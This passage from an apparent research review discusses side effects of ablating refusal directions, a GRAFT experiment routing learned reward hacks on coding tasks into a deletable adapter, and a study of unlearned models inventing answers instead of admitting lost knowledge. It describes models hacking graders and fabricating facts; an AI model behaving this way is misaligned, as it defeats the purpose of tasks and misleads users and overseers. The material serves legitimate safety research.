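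To separate the intended effect from collateral damage, it helps to check whether the change also appears on prompts the original model never refused, and whether a random edit of the same size produces it. Greater compliance with harmful requests is the intended effect, because it follows from removing refusal and random directions don't cause it. Lost maths ability is collateral damage, since models don't normally refuse school arithmetic. Llama's worse moral judgement is also collateral damage, but its refusal direction apparently carried moral information too, so any edit that removes the whole direction would cause the loss.

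Some changes are harder to classify. A model that objects less might follow instructions better and accept more false claims, which would fit the 20B model's higher IFEval and lower TruthfulQA scores. But IFEval was already up 2.8% in a version with a measured shift of 0.0, so some of that gain is probably noise, and Gemma's IFEval score fell. Such changes are likely to be even harder to classify in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) ablated refusal directions in four of them and found refusal harder to separate cleanly from general ability than in ordinary chat models.

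### Told to cheat, and not cheating

Ward and colleagues also used GRAFT in supervised training, where a model learns to imitate recorded solutions. GRAFT routes unwanted behaviour into a removable adapter. The solutions came from Terminal Wrench, a collection of coding tasks that leading language models had worked through over many turns. Half the solutions in the training set were hacks, meaning they passed the grading but defeated the purpose of the task.

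Ward and colleagues labelled a random 20% of the hacks. These labelled hacks made up 10% of all the records, so about 44% of the unlabelled records were also hacks. They trained Qwen3-32B with GRAFT as before. The labelled hacks trained only the forget adapter, and the unlabelled records trained both adapters, except for a random 1% that replaced the anchor tasks and trained only the retain adapter.

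The model then had up to 64 turns on each of 99 new tasks whose grading it could exploit. In one version of the test, the prompt told the model to find solutions that subverted the task. Grading code and a second language model checked the results.

| Qwen3-32B model | Tasks hacked when told to cheat |
|---|---|
| No further training | About 30% |
| Trained on perfectly filtered records | About 30% |
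| Two adapters without routing, one then deleted | About 80% |
| GRAFT | 0% |

GRAFT's model solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on filtered records. Ward and colleagues read its work and found only genuine attempts to solve the tasks, with no failed attempts to cheat.

This result counts against the claim that deletion leaves a model as if it had never learned the behaviour. The model trained on perfectly filtered records is the right reference, because this training never showed it a hack. It cheated on request about as often as the untrained model, while GRAFT's model didn't cheat at all. GRAFT's model therefore has a reluctance to cheat that the reference model lacks, and this reluctance remained after the forget adapter was deleted. Developers may welcome it, but it is still an effect of training on the hacks.

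One possible cause is that the retain adapter learned to counteract the forget adapter. Let the probability of a hack be σ(f + r), where f comes from the forget adapter and r from everything else. Suppose labelled hacks raise f to 3. To match the 44% of hacks among the unlabelled records, f + r has to be ln(0.44/0.56) = −0.24, so r falls to −3.24. Deleting f then leaves a hack probability of σ(−3.24), or about 4%. Filtered training causes much less of this, because a model that rarely hacks has little to correct when it learns to imitate an honest solution. The 1% of records that train the retain adapter alone would raise r again, but only weakly. Ward and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the remaining network may instead have become less responsive to this kind of instruction for some other reason.

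They warn that a model which ignores an instruction to hack may not be desirable, because it isn't doing what the user asked. They present the result only as evidence that GRAFT can effectively reduce a tendency. The result also comes from a single training run per method. Even for this one model, a true hack rate of 3% would produce no hacks in 99 tasks about one time in 20. The gap from 30% is far too large to be due to the choice of tasks, but another training run might give a different result.

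Without the instruction to cheat, nearly all the methods, including the adapters without routing, led to hacks on fewer than about 5% of tasks. Only training on all the records as usual, or leaving out just the labelled hacks, led to more. The adapters without routing also solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT. A developer who tested only without the instruction would have missed the difference between 0% and 80%.

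### Admitting what is gone

A model that has lost some knowledge might say it doesn't know, or it might invent an answer. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested whether models are honest about this loss after each of nine unlearning methods. They asked open-ended questions based on the WMDP biology test, counted how often a model declined to answer or said it didn't know, and asked again when it did either. The table shows some of the results.

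| Model | Declined the first time | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR (a method related to RMU), then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU made the model worse at biology without making it more likely to say that it couldn't answer. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, the RMU model made up a description, while a model edited with negative preference optimisation (NPO) repeated meaningless tokens.

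Multiple-choice questions can make edited models look more honest than they are. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, models edited by NPO and similar methods chose it often, but they chose it about as often when it was replaced with "I like the weather in California". With the options shuffled, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, both close to the 20% expected from guessing, so it had been avoiding the first four positions rather than reporting ignorance.

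ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, uses RMU's forget term but replaces the random direction with one extracted from 20 prompts that the RMU model declined. It therefore substitutes refusal for the original answer, and steadier refusal is weak evidence of what the weights contain. Another method in their comparison taught the model to decline many questions that it could still answer correctly in multiple-choice form.

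All nine methods train the model towards or away from something, so the study doesn't show how honest a model is after a pure deletion. It also has no data-filtered model for comparison, and such a model might invent answers too. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) gives some idea of what to expect. It trains a removable module on the Harry Potter books. With the module off, the model predicted the books about as well as one retrained without them. Given the opening words of the first book, it wrote fluently about a city council and a meeting of colleges, with no sign that anything was missing.

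The method in *BLADE* (2026) trains a model to be maximally uncertain on forget data, and the model sometimes answers with strings that aren't language. *BLADE* argues that obvious nonsense misleads users less than a plausible wrong answer, and that an output filter could replace the nonsense with "I don't know". Deletion doesn't by default make a model signal that it can't answer. A developer who wants that signal has to add it, and should first test what the deletion removed, because training the model to refuse could hide any knowledge that is left.
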